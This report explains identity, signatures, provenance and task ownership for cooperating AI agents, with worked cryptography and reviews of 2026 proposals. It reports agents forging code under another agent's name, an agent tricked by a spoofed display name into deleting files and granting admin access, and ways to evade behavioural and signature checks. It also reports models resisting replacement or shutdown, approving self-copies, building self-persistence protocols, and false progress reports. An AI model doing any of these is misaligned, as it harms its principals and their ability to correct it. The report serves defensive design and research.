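# Identity, signatures, mailboxes and task ownership among AI agents

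## What AI agents lack when they work together

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little human direction. Companies now run many agents at once in the same codebase, market or online forum, where the agents need four things that people in a shared workplace take for granted: lasting names (persistent identifiers), a way to check who wrote a message (cryptographic signatures), somewhere to leave messages (mailboxes), and a rule about who does which job (task ownership). Computing has had versions of all four for decades, but a newly started agent has none of them unless somebody builds them in.

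### Agents, instances, harnesses and principals

NIST (2026), the US standards agency, defines AI agents as software that uses data and algorithms to perform tasks autonomously, which would also cover plenty of software with no language model in it. Today's coding agents are language models running in a loop with tools, memory and a goal. An ordinary program sends the model text containing its instructions, its goal and a history of what has happened so far. The model replies with text that may include a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file or run some tests. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the history and calls the model again, repeating this until a reply contains no tool request.

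The harness is the software around the model. Anthropic's engineering post *Scaling Managed Agents* describes it as the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls. Harnesses commonly also store an agent's memory and keys. An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context, the text that copy has to work from. Thousands of instances can share the same weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, such as a developer who wants a bug fixed.

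These definitions explain why a new instance starts with so little. The weights are identical in every copy, so they contain nothing about which copy is running or what it did yesterday. Anything specific to one agent has to come from its context, which the harness assembles afresh for each session. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's engineers as saying that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 Claude agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, over nearly 2,000 sessions. Every session opened in a fresh container (an isolated computing environment) with no context, and he had to instruct the agents to keep progress files so that agents in later sessions could see where the work stood.

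A harness can also keep records and assign names. Anthropic's managed service writes each event to a log outside the model's context, and if the harness crashes, a new one looks up the session by its ID and resumes from the last event. In an experimental feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, one "lead" session starts several teammates and names each of them. But according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the software deletes the team's configuration when the session ends, and a lead that a user later resumes may try to message teammates that no longer exist.

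### Tools and peers

None of this matters much when one agent uses another as a tool. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes the simplest arrangement, in which a session gives a subagent a side task in a prompt, and the subagent works on it in its own context and returns a summary. The caller can tell where the answer came from because it comes back through the same call. The caller also divides up the work, so the subagents don't need to agree on who does what. A subagent's work is usually finished once it returns its answer, so it can forget everything afterwards.

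A long-lived peer has its own goal, often from a different principal, and neither peer can give the other orders. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of paired coding tasks based on this situation. In the harder pairs, both requests require changes to the same piece of code. For example, one developer might want a list sorted ignoring capitalization, while another wants an option for descending order. A programmer who sees both requests can satisfy both, but two solutions written separately do not fit together.

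The researchers gave one instance of Claude Opus 4.8 both requests in each of these pairs and had it delegate each request to a subagent. The final program satisfied both requests in 58% of cases. When two instances of the same model split the same pairs, working in parallel and unaware of each other, the figure was 16%. It was 26% when each instance was told that a peer existed, but that gain was too small to rule out chance.

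Two human programmers in this position could rely on what they know of each other and on the expectation that they will meet again. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents in a market have "no reputation to lose", no court to hear a complaint, and no colleagues who remember earlier dealings.

### Three agents and one program

Suppose a developer has a small billing program that rounds sales tax wrongly, misreads some dates and crashes on an empty order. She starts three coding agents, all instances of one model in the same harness, and gives each the same instruction to repair the program. The agents share a repository, which holds the program's files and a history of changes to them. Each agent edits its own copy and sends its finished changes, called commits, back to the repository. This report calls the agents A, B and C, but they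 have no names in the system, no way to exchange messages and no division of tasks.

Overlapping work among AI agents is fairly common. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier work on 33,596 pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a shared program) from agents, 79.4% of which were open at the same time as another agent's.

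The three agents run the tests, find the tax fault at the top of the list of failures, and all fix it. Near-identical agents are especially prone to this because they differ only in context, harness and model. In one Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents picked the same name for a new branch, a separate line of work in a repository. Task ownership, a record of which agent has which job, is meant to prevent duplicated work.

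Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, measured the effect of such a record in a simulation with 32 scripted agents and a pool of abstract tasks. With no coordination, 78% of completed jobs repeated one that another agent had already finished. Letting agents claim tasks exclusively reduced this only to 64%, because a claim keeps two agents from doing a job at once but doesn't keep one of them from redoing it later. Adding a shared record of finished tasks reduced it to zero. The design nearly guaranteed this result, since the agents always consulted the record and skipped whatever it listed. Language models are less reliable. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, paired agents that could message each other and found that they sometimes duplicated work even after a warning, though the models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old.

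Task ownership also requires work that can be divided into separate tasks. Carlini's agents could claim a task by writing a small text file to the repository, and this worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. But compiling the Linux kernel was one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so running 16 agents didn't help. They made progress again after Carlini changed the tests so that different agents faced bugs in different files.

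Overwriting can happen even when the agents choose different faults. Suppose A fixes the rounding and B fixes the crash, both in the same function. A commits first. B, working from an older copy, then replaces the whole function with its own version, which erases A's fix. The version-control software will flag many such conflicts, but somebody still has to resolve them, and B cannot ask A what the lines were for. In 58% of the failed parallel runs on Mediratta and colleagues' harder pairs, each agent's code passed its own tests but no combination of the two passed both sets.

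Having the agents take turns raised success from 16% to 54%, but on these pairs the second agent still overwrote the first one's work in 23% of handovers. Across all sequential runs with an overwrite, the first developer's request was satisfied 37% of the time, against 73% in runs without one. Overwriting rose from 15% to 30% of handovers when the second agent could see the history of edits. The transcripts suggest this happened because agents compared the earlier edits with their own instructions and took them for failed attempts at the same job. The history did not include the other agent's instructions.

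Extending ownership from tasks to files can help prevent this failure, and Anthropic advises users of agent teams to give each teammate a different set of files for this reason. A mailbox would also help by letting B ask A about the function before replacing it. Giving each agent a separate working copy is a weaker remedy because it only postpones the conflict until someone merges the copies.

A week later the billing program starts charging some customers tax twice. The developer searches the history, finds the commit that caused it, and sees her own name on it, because all three agents commit through her account. This happens on a large scale in real projects. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) includes an audit of a repository in which language-model sessions made all 2,778 commits. Of these, 1,990 were recorded under human accounts, with no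 sign that an agent had made them.

Such marks depend on the tool and the developer's workflow. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that some agents add themselves as co-author of a commit, a few appear as its author, and others leave no sign. For this reason, *AgenTag* (2026) treats the submitting account as an unreliable guide to authorship and looks instead for traces of how each coding agent works. These may distinguish one company's agent from another's, but probably not A from B, which run the same model in the same harness. A co-author line reading "Claude" would fit all three agents.

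The developer needs a persistent identity for each agent, a name or key that others can recognise across sessions. She also needs signatures, because a name in a text field is easy to fake. A signature is a number computed from a message and a private key, and others can check it. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents with conflicting goals deployed malicious code disguised as another agent's.

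The last failure is a false report. C reads in the shared progress file that the date fault is fixed and all tests pass, so it moves on. The dates are still wrong. Any of the three agents could have written the line, including C in an earlier session. Khatua and colleagues list unverifiable claims about the state of the code among the ways their agents broke commitments to each other. C could quickly rerun the tests in this case, but a report such as "I read the whole log and found nothing" saves effort only if the reader can rely on it.

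If a mailbox or message board recorded the sender of each message, with signatures to back up the record, agents could trace the false line to its source. This would not correct the dates, but the other agents could give less weight to the next report from that source and so begin to track its reputation.

### Identification, authentication and authorisation

The developer's obvious first step is to give the agents names. Names provide identification, which security engineers distinguish from authentication and authorisation, and each of the three can hold without the others. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) lists all three among the principles to apply to agents. Identification attaches a name or other identifier to a party, as when a commit carries the label "B". Authentication checks who the party is, in this case whether the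 commit really came from B. Authorisation checks what the party may do, such as whether B may change the tax code.

AI agents often identify themselves without being authenticated. Under Google's A2A protocol, a standard for communication between agents, each agent publishes an "Agent Card", a file on the web that lists its name and skills. These cards are self-declared, as *AI Identity* (2026) points out, so a malicious operator can publish any card it likes.

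In a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher changed their display name on the chat service Discord to match that of an agent's principal, then wrote to the agent in a new private channel. The agent relied on the name and the tone of the conversation to identify the sender, and complied with requests to shut down the system, delete files and hand over administrator access. Discord also gives every account a permanent user ID, and the suggested partial remedy was to put the principal's ID into the agent's instructions so that the agent could check something more reliable than a display name.

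An agent can also be authenticated without being authorised. When one Claude Code teammate messages another, the harness labels the message as coming from another Claude session, not from the user. Even if the recipient is certain who sent the message, Anthropic's rules do not let the sender approve a permission request on the user's behalf. A teammate that is refused an action cannot get around the refusal by passing the action to another teammate.

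An access token, a string that grants entry to a repository, can authorise an agent without identifying it. Anthropic's managed service sets up each repository's token so that an agent can send changes without handling the token itself. This protects the token from theft. But if several agents used the same token, the repository would accept changes from any of them, and the token would not show which agent had sent each change. A separate log of each session might show that.

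Signatures can authenticate even a party that nobody can name. If two messages carry valid signatures from the same unknown key, whoever controls that key signed both.

A developer can register a key for an agent, B, have the harness sign B's commits with it, and list the files B may change. The repository can then check that each of B's commits is signed with the key and changes only the listed files. These checks don't establish whether an agent using the key next month, perhaps with a newer model and none of the old context, is still the same agent.

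## What makes an agent the same agent over time

Suppose the developer gives each of her three agents its own signing key and keeps them running for a year. In that time she will probably move them to a newer model, the harness may lose some of B's notes, and in a busy week she may run two copies of B. Whether the result is still B depends on what the name "B" is tied to, which could plausibly be the model's weights, the agent's memory and context, its key or account, its role, or its principal.

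A person's memories, passwords and job rarely get separated, because they all belong to someone with one body. Agents have no single body to keep these things together. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that even a single conversation with a language model can move between chips in different parts of the world.

### Five things a name can follow

If identity depends on the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, then two agents are the same whenever they run the same weights. Anyone who has the weights file can check this by computing its hash, a short string that changes if anything in the file changes. The drawback is that A, B and C are then one agent, along with every other instance of that model.

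If identity follows memory and context, B is whichever agent continues from B's transcripts and notes. John Locke's theory of personal identity similarly ties a person to a connected series of mental states rather than to a body.

A key or account is a simpler test, since whoever can sign with B's private key or log in to B's account counts as B. If identity follows a role, "the agent that maintains the tax code" is whichever agent has that job today, just as the treasurer is whoever holds that office. If identity follows the principal, all that matters is whom the agent acts for, and the developer's three agents are all extensions of her.

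### The hard cases

Assume that things start out tidy. A looks after the dates, B the tax code and C the orders, and each has its own key and notes. Then something happens to B:

- The harness copies B, including its notes and key, and both copies work on the tax code.
- The developer upgrades B's model and leaves everything else alone.
- Someone wipes B's notes and transcripts, or restores them from last week's backup.
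- A stranger steals B's key and uses it with a different model and none of B's notes.
- The developer retires B and gives its notes and job to a successor with a newer model and a new key.

The table shows whether the resulting agent is still B under each criterion. The top row compares A with B before anything has gone wrong.

| Is this B? | Weights | Memory and context | Key or account | Role | Principal |
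|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, today | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Both copies of B | Yes | Yes, but less so as they diverge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B with an upgraded model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B with its memory wiped | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B restored from last week's backup | Yes | Yes, minus the last week | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The stranger with B's key | No | No | Yes | No | No |
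| The successor with B's notes and job | No | Yes, as far as the notes go | No | Yes | Yes |

Weights and principal fail even without the hard cases, since neither distinguishes A from B. If the key determines identity, the thief at the bottom of the table counts as B and the successor doesn't, though most people dealing with the billing program would want the opposite. The developer could make the successor count as B by giving it the old key, but then nobody outside would know that the agent using the key had changed.

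If B is copied, none of the five criteria can determine which of the two agents is B. Both meet every criterion equally well at the moment of copying, and only their memories will slowly distinguish them, so someone has to set a rule.

### Which criterion for which purpose

Suppose B has made 200 commits without a fault and the developer wants to know whether she still needs to check the next one. If B's model has been upgraded, that record tells her less, because the new model may be better or worse at tax rules even though B's name, key and job haven't changed. Keeping the same weights doesn't guarantee the same behaviour either. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) notes that separate instances of one system can behave differently because of their users' instructions, a malfunction or an attacker who has hijacked one of them. For predicting behaviour, then, "the same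 agent" should mean the same weights with much the same memory, and a change to either is a reason to go back to checking.

Memory is nearly all that matters for continuing a conversation. If agent A wants to know why agent B rewrote the rounding function, B can still answer after an upgrade if it has its old notes. If B's memory has been wiped, it can only read the code and guess, even with the same weights. Some requests don't depend on B's memory at all. For example, if A wants permission to edit the tax code, any agent in B's role can give it.

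Blame is harder, because people assign it for different reasons. Customers who have paid tax twice need somebody who can refund them. Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin" identity for the link between an AI's action and a responsible human, and compare it to the rules that make banks identify their customers. The principal is the right criterion here, since a copied, wiped or upgraded B still has the same one. The developer, however, needs to know which of her agents made the faulty commit. B's key is good evidence of that, provided nobody has stolen or shared it.

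Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity won't be enough once agents work for long periods with little supervision. A principal who takes reasonable care may still be unable to foresee or monitor what an agent does, so the law would need to sanction the agent itself. That requires "thick" identity, which means sorting AI systems into units that each pursue a coherent set of goals. They give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, in which Anna is blamed for whatever Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty. If both twins are happy so long as either of them gets what she wants, a sanction has to fall on both to have any effect.

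The same holds for the three coding agents. Suppose the developer responds to a bad commit by taking away B's write access. If B wants to finish the tax code itself, the penalty sets back its goal. If all three agents only want somebody to finish it, A can make the same bad commit tomorrow, and the penalty has done little to hinder them.

None of the five criteria tracks goals directly. An agent's goals come partly from training and partly from its instructions and notes, so agents with the same weights may or may not share them. Observers have to infer them from behaviour, and Arbel and colleagues concede that two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals. Their remedy is a company that humans own and AI agents run, and whose property a court could seize. They expect the agents in charge to give control only to other agents with the same goals, so the boundaries would emerge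 on their own.

This depends on agents responding to penalties. Arbel and colleagues infer that they will, because agents already adapt to costs and obstacles during a task. They also offer an online simulation in which language models react to changing legal incentives. This evidence makes deterrence plausible, but it does not show that a penalty would deter an agent in the middle of real work.

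People rarely care about the key for its own sake, but a stranger can check it from a distance, whereas an outsider usually can't inspect B's weights or notes. It therefore makes sense to use a key, or some other identifier that outsiders can verify, as the agent's handle, and to attach the facts about model, history and principal to it.

### Identifiers that record copies and upgrades

Chan and colleagues made an early proposal along these lines, based on how other industries identify things. An aircraft's tail number identifies one plane and lets people look up its maintenance history and information about every plane of that type. Their ID for an AI system would contain a unique identifier for one instance and a set of attributes, such as safety documentation or a list of past incidents. By an instance they mean roughly one chat session, defined by its initial user and its history of interaction.

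The identifier has two parts, one for the system and one for the instance, which lets it handle several of the hard cases. If the company changes the underlying model, or a user fine-tunes it (trains it further on new data), the system part changes. If a user reloads a saved session, Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that it should keep its old ID, because earlier incidents may help explain what it does next. If a session splits into two branches, each branch gets a new ID linked to their common ancestor. If software combines several instances into one, the combined instance gets a new ID linked to those of its parts.

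These links handle copying better than any single criterion in the table. Anyone who meets either copy of B can look up what B did before the split and tell the two copies apart after it, without having to decide which is the real B.

The weak point is that the company running the system has to notice that a copy exists. A user can paste the text of an old session into a new one, and nothing will link the two. Coding agents do something similar every day when they start a new session and read the notes from the last one. This falls between a reload and a fresh start, and the rules for new and reloaded instances don't settle which it counts as. The successor that inherits B's notes poses the same problem, because it would look unrelated to B unless the developer recorded the connection.

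Chan and colleagues call ID theft "instance spoofing", where an attacker uses somebody else's ID for their own instance. They suggest binding the ID cryptographically to each output, so that an attacker can't simply copy it onto something else. A user could still lend an ID willingly, but Chan and colleagues think people may hesitate because the borrower could do lasting damage to the ID's reputation.

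### The ABCD framework

More recently, *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposed the ABCD framework, which records four aspects of an agent separately. It is a formal model for agents that trade or make payments where no central authority registers everyone.

A is the algorithmic fingerprint, a hash of the model's weights together with its version and settings. B is the behavioural fingerprint, a set of measurements of the running agent, such as its response time and how often it refuses requests. C is the cryptographic identity, a pair of keys and an identifier derived from the public one. D is delegation, a signed record of which human is responsible for the agent, what it may do and until when. In the worked example, Alice authorises a trading bot to make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days.

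Keeping these layers separate clarifies some of the hard cases. After an honest upgrade, the agent would register a new algorithmic fingerprint under its old key, so others could see that the model had changed but the key had not. But no layer directly records memory. If someone wiped the agent's notes, it would still pass the checks on its algorithm, key and delegation, and its behavioural fingerprint would change only if the loss affected something the framework measures.

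A dishonest upgrade is more difficult. Suppose someone secretly replaces the bot's model with a cheaper or malicious one. The registered hash is now wrong, but outsiders can't recompute it because the weights stay private. The framework therefore looks for a change in behaviour. For each measure it compares the observed value with a baseline and raises an alarm if

|observed − baseline| > τ

where τ is the tolerance for that measure. In the example, the bot's response time has averaged 200 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 15, and the tolerance is three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. An observed value of 280 sets off the alarm, while 230 would not.

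Ramil and colleagues prove that the check detects a swapped model if the swap moves at least one measure beyond its tolerance. They say it is still an open question how many real swaps the check would catch, and they report no experiment with real agents. An attacker can escape detection by staying within every tolerance, and the researchers suggest making this harder by monitoring more measures and setting the tolerances statistically. A slow network can also trigger a false alarm. A longer observation period reduces such noise but delays detection.

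The proof that nobody can impersonate a registered agent also assumes that the attacker doesn't have the agent's private key. An attacker who has the key passes the signature check. The behavioural check might expose the attacker if the stolen identity starts to act differently. The delegation limits the damage because it expires after 30 days and Alice can revoke it sooner.

The framework relies on the key, not a behavioural fingerprint, to tell apart two instances of one model. Ramil and colleagues call the model hash a "partial identifier" because agents from the same release share it. Response times and refusal rates should also be nearly the same for A and B. The framework's list of behavioural attributes also includes records of decisions and patterns of interaction, which could diverge as the agents build up different notes, but these would probably also change if A and B swapped jobs.

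### Six agents and a proof of continuity

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether agents grow apart. It describes an experiment that ran six agents for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026, with long-term memory, internet access and a limited budget. The agents had no assigned task and were set up to keep themselves going. A seventh agent changed the code under human supervision.

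The researchers measured how distinct the six agents became. They converted the agents' self-directed writing into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar content near each other, and calculated how tightly each agent's texts clustered. The score was near zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and stayed well above its starting level through June. But the score for the agents' Discord conversations stayed near zero.

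This suggests that agents with separate histories become distinguishable, at least by what they write about when left alone. It doesn't settle the question for A and B. The six agents ran on four different models, and the score pools all of them, so it doesn't show whether the two that ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 could be told apart. Subject matter may also account for much of the result. Of those two, sami wrote essays and uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music, but somebody impersonating sami could write essays too. The measure also found almost nothing to distinguish the agents in conversation, where another agent would most need to recognise sami.

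The agents also faced the question of identity in practice. Each time an agent woke, the harness loaded files in which the agent had described itself and its policies. One agent remarked on this routine in its logs, then chose the name sami and rewrote its self-description around a greeting that began "To the next self who wakes up: good morning."

Sami later proposed a three-part "proof of life", which the others adopted. The aim was to distinguish an agent that runs by itself from a person who prompts a model by hand and passes off the output as an agent's. To pass, an agent needs:

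- a credential earned by getting through an authentication gateway without help;
- a continuous record of running on its own budget;
- signatures from established agents that recognise it as a continuing peer.

For the signatures, the agents sign hashes of one another's memory states.

The gateway credential shows only that an agent once managed something unaided. The budget record connects one day to the next, but it could continue unbroken if someone replaced the model or the memory. Peer signatures come closest to showing that this is the same agent, because they tie a particular state of its memory to witnesses who have dealt with it before. But the hash changes with every new note, so peers have to keep signing. Two copies made from one snapshot would have the same hash, so both could present the same signatures. The witnesses may also be easy to fool if they know sami mainly from chat,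 and their signatures prove little if one party secretly controls several of them.

Under the "Escape Pod" protocol, which the agents made themselves, an encrypted copy of an agent may move to a new machine only after the group has agreed that its old host is dead. This prevents two samis from running at once if the group is right, but there could be two if the old machine was only offline. Masumori and colleagues present these schemes as a case study and describe no attempt to defeat them.

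Masumori and colleagues say that the agents built these institutions themselves, but the researchers influenced the setting considerably. In late April they removed a default instruction not to pursue self-preservation, described the agents instead as "artificial life, living in the real world", and changed the label "Assistant" to "Self" in the transcripts. Self-initiated messages rose steeply afterwards, and the researchers say they can't cleanly separate the effect of the new wording from spontaneous development.

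Humans also created accounts, repaired failures and added features the agents had requested. From 9 May they paid each agent $15 a day, because none could earn enough to survive. They didn't direct the agents' day-to-day behaviour, but they didn't hide the project's purpose, and several agents discussed it. The proof of life is an interesting design, but it is weak evidence that other agents would invent something similar unprompted, because people had set these agents up to care about their own persistence.

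### What a model means by "I"

An agent's own statement of who it is can be poor evidence of its identity, because the answer may depend on how the question is worded. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked several models questions such as "Which version of Claude are you?" OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash readily answered that they were Claude 2.0. Both models are now old, and newer ones may resist leading questions better.

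Training can also change what a model means by "I". In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) made five versions of each of five models with public weights. They taught each version that "I" refers to a different thing: its weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The training texts contained statements about identity but no wishes, plans or value judgements. The researchers then gave the models written scenarios with a fixed set of options.

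One scenario described another deployment with the same weights, context, goal and preferences. Before training, fewer than 1% of the models' responses counted it as "me". After training, the figure was 70% for versions taught to identify with their weights, 80% for their goal, 83% for their preferences and 0% for the running process. The running-process view is stricter than the memory criterion in the table, because even an exact replay of B's context would count as a different agent.

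These differences affected how readily the models accepted being replaced, which matters for smooth handovers between agents. In another scenario, a maintainer proposed to shut the model down and give its work to an identical deployment. The untrained models approved in 47% of cases, the weights versions in 74% and the running-process versions in 11%. When the replacement was an unrelated model, approval by the weights versions dropped to 18%.

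Training models to identify with something that can exist in many copies also made them more inclined to copy themselves. Their approval of an extra copy that served no purpose rose from 15% to between 42% and 53%. When asked to configure a more capable successor, models without this training almost always had it follow the operator. Versions trained to identify with their family, goal or preferences chose to train the successor as their own continuation in 43% to 48% of responses.

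The models made these choices in hypothetical scenarios and had no tools to act on them, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, that hint at a related effect in behaviour. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy.

If models differ in this way, the difference affects what a developer can usefully promise them. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because they might act to avoid shutdown. As Arbel and colleagues point out, such a promise works only if what the company preserves shares the agent's goals. The promise would give an agent that identified with its running process no reason to accept being switched off.

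## What a cryptographic signature proves, and what it does not

Suppose A finishes its repairs to the billing program and writes "tests pass on commit X" in the shared progress file. C has to decide whether to rely on that line. The name beside it could be fake, but if A's harness signs the line, C can check that it came from someone with A's private key and that nobody has altered it since.

### Signing and checking a message

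A signer uses a pair of keys, two matching numbers that a program generates together. The signer keeps the private key and can give the public key to anyone, because no existing computer could feasibly work out the private key from it. The public key doesn't identify its owner, so an agent checking a signature also needs a trustworthy list that matches keys to agents, perhaps one that the developer keeps in the repository.

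The scheme also needs a hash function, a program that computes hashes like the one for a file of model weights. The same text always gives the same hash, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash.

The usual scheme in new systems is Ed25519, whose public keys are 32 bytes long and whose signatures are 64. Signing and checking A's line takes four steps:

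1. A's harness gives the line and A's private key to a signing program.
2. The program hashes the line along with some other values, combines the result with the private key, and returns the signature.
3. The harness posts the line and the signature together.
4. C's harness looks up A's public key and runs a checking program, which recomputes the hash and reports whether the line, the signature and the key fit together.

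The arithmetic is fairly short. Ed25519 uses points on a curve, which a computer can add together. Adding a fixed point G to itself k times is easy, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover k from the result. The private key supplies the secret number k, and the public key is the point P = k·G. To sign a message, the program derives another secret number r from the private key and the message, and computes R = r·G. It then hashes R, P and the message to get a number h, and calculates

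s = r + h·k

where the sum wraps around at a large fixed number. The signature is R and s. The checking program tests whether s·G = R + h·P. For a genuine signature both sides equal (r + h·k)·G, and a forger who doesn't have k has no feasible way to find an s that works.

If someone changes one character, so that the line reads "commit Y", C's harness computes a different h, the two sides no longer match, and the check fails. C can't tell from the failed check who changed the line or what the original text was.

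Here X stands for the commit's ID, which Git, the version-control software, computes as a hash of the commit's files, its description and the ID of the commit before it. The signed line therefore refers to one exact version of the program. "Tests pass on the main branch" would be much weaker, because the branch may have changed by the time C reads it.

### Replay

An old signature remains valid, so someone can resend a signed message to make it take effect again, which is called a replay attack. Suppose the developer has a script that releases a commit whenever it receives A's signed statement that the tests pass on it. On Monday A signs that statement for commit X, and the script releases X. On Tuesday the developer discovers that X charges some customers tax twice, and goes back to the previous version. Anyone who kept a copy of Monday's message can now resend it, and the script will release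 X again because A did sign the message and it hasn't been altered.

A can prevent Tuesday's replay by including the time in the message, provided the script refuses any message more than ten minutes old. The time has to be inside the signed text, because an attacker could change a time outside it without invalidating the signature.

A replay within the ten minutes would still work. To stop that, A adds a nonce, a long random number that it uses only once, and the script rejects any message whose nonce it has already seen. The script can delete each nonce after ten minutes, because the timestamp check would then reject the message anyway. Alternatively, the script can choose the nonce, send it to A, and accept only a signed reply that contains it. This method doesn't depend on A's clock.

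A second script may also release commits to a test copy of the program. If A meant its message for that script, an attacker could forward it to the live script, which would accept it because it has no record of the nonce. A should therefore also name the recipient in the signed text. The message might read "To the test-release script: tests pass on commit X, Monday 14:00", followed by the nonce.

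The timestamp on a signature is only the signer's claim, because anyone with the signing key can enter any date. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) defines a signature's creation time as one "asserted by the signer".

### From signatures to provenance

Provenance is the record of where a file or message came from and what has happened to it since. Signed commits are the simplest case. If each of the three agents signs its own commits, the developer can trace the double-tax fault to a key instead of finding her own name on every commit. Signed commits would also have made it harder for the agents in Anthropic's experiment to disguise their code as another agent's, as long as they couldn't use each other's keys.

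Each commit's ID depends on the one before it, so altering an old commit changes all the later IDs. But some common ways of merging changes rewrite the commits, and the rewritten versions lose their original signatures.

A hash-linked log does the same for actions. Each entry contains the hash of the previous entry, so if someone edits entry 41, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 42. To hide the edit, they would have to rebuild every later entry and, if the entries are signed, sign them all again, which someone with the private key could do. Anyone who can write to the log could also delete the newest entries without breaking a link. An outsider who keeps a copy of the latest hash can detect both kinds of tampering. But the log can't reveal actions that nobody recorded.

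A stranger still doesn't know whose key it is. A credential provides this information in a statement signed by an issuer, such as "this key belongs to agent B, which may edit the tax code until 31 December". The stranger checks the issuer's signature on the credential, then B's signature on the commit. He needs to know only the issuer's key in advance, but he also has to trust that the issuer checked its facts. Agents can also issue credentials to other agents, which is one way to record delegation.

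### Standards and proposals in 2026

Signatures for web traffic are the most settled of these. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, made *HTTP Message Signatures* a Proposed Standard in February 2024, as RFC 9421. TLS, the protocol websites use to encrypt their connections, protects a message only within one connection. A request often passes through several, for instance when a company's gateway forwards it to another server.

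RFC 9421 puts the signature in the request. The sender chooses which parts to sign, such as the address and certain headers. The sender and receiver both write those parts out in the same standard form, so a gateway can reorder the headers without invalidating the signature. To cover the body, the sender adds its hash as a header and signs that header. The RFC describes the mechanism as a toolkit that isn't enough by itself. Each application has to specify which parts a sender must sign, which algorithms are acceptable and where to find the keys.

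Web Bot Auth makes those choices for bots, including AI agents. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) is the current draft. A bot's provider publishes its public keys at a web address and includes that address in every signed request. The website fetches the keys, checks the signature, and can then recognise, limit or block the bot by that address.

This is already deployed, but it isn't a standard yet. Meunier (2025) announced the first drafts in May 2025 with a live demonstration, and the current draft allows for existing deployments that still send an older format. The IETF working group had planned to submit its specifications for approval by 30 April 2026, according to the explainer *web-bot-auth*, but the draft of 1 September is still a working document.

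A signature protects only the parts of a request that it covers. Under the draft, a bot signs at least the website's domain, the address of its own keys and a period of validity, which Meunier and Major recommend keeping to 24 hours or less. If the bot signs only these, anyone who observes the request can reuse its signature on a different request to the same site until that period ends. For example, a signature made to read a price list would also pass the check on a request to place an order.

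Bots can sign more than the minimum, and a website can request a nonce, but the draft requires neither. This is partly because most bots only read pages, and a compulsory hash of the body would force them to hold data in memory that they could otherwise stream.

Web Bot Auth would not automatically distinguish A from B either, because the key belongs to the provider. If a provider wants websites to tell two agents apart, Meunier and Major advise giving each agent its own key and its own address.

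Any operator can publish any Agent Card. For agents that deal directly with each other, version 1.0 of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* partly fixes this problem by letting a provider sign its card. The provider removes the signature field and certain fields that hold only default values, puts the rest in a standard order and signs the result. A client prepares the card the same way before checking the signature. If the two programs disagree about which fields to remove, a genuine signature will fail the check.

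Ghumare (2026) reports in *A2A v1.0* that the Python and JavaScript toolkits for A2A both include functions to sign and check cards. Signing is optional, however, and the specification only recommends that clients check a signature before trusting a card. The *Card Signing* documentation for AG2, an agent framework, describes signing and checking as separate opt-in features.

Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which a card copies a trusted one and changes only the address where clients send their work. Signatures catch this if the client already has the real provider's key. But a card's signature block may give the web address of the key, so an attacker can sign the copied card with their own key and link to it. A client that fetches this key without checking whose it is will find the signature valid. Ghumare says signing protects the card's integrity but does not establish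 identity, so the client has to decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most ambitious and least tested of these schemes. A central registry signs an identity card for each agent, which ties together the agent's identifier, its public key and the broadest permissions it can ever have. Before signing, the registry verifies the developer's key, the hash of the agent's code and the login of the person who deploys it, and it records where the agent will run. An intruder who takes over only the deployer's account therefore can't register different code under the developer's name.

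InterSAGE's audit trail is a hash-linked log with a signed entry for every tool call, message, payment and delegation. A separate program, the "kernel", holds the private key. The agent can ask the kernel for a signature but never sees the key, so an attacker who takes control of the model can't forge older entries.

Zou and colleagues call this a positioning paper and leave formal proofs, speed measurements and attack tests to later work. The procedure two agents use to identify themselves to each other suggests that those tests are needed. Each agent's kernel picks a random nonce, signs it and sends it to the other agent. As published, the signed text doesn't include the recipient, and neither side signs the nonce that the other chose. Suppose A once sent a signed nonce to a dishonest agent, D. D could forward it to B, which has never seen it, and pass as A. The design gives each nonce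 a lifetime of 60 seconds, but B can't check the nonce's age because the signed text doesn't include a time.

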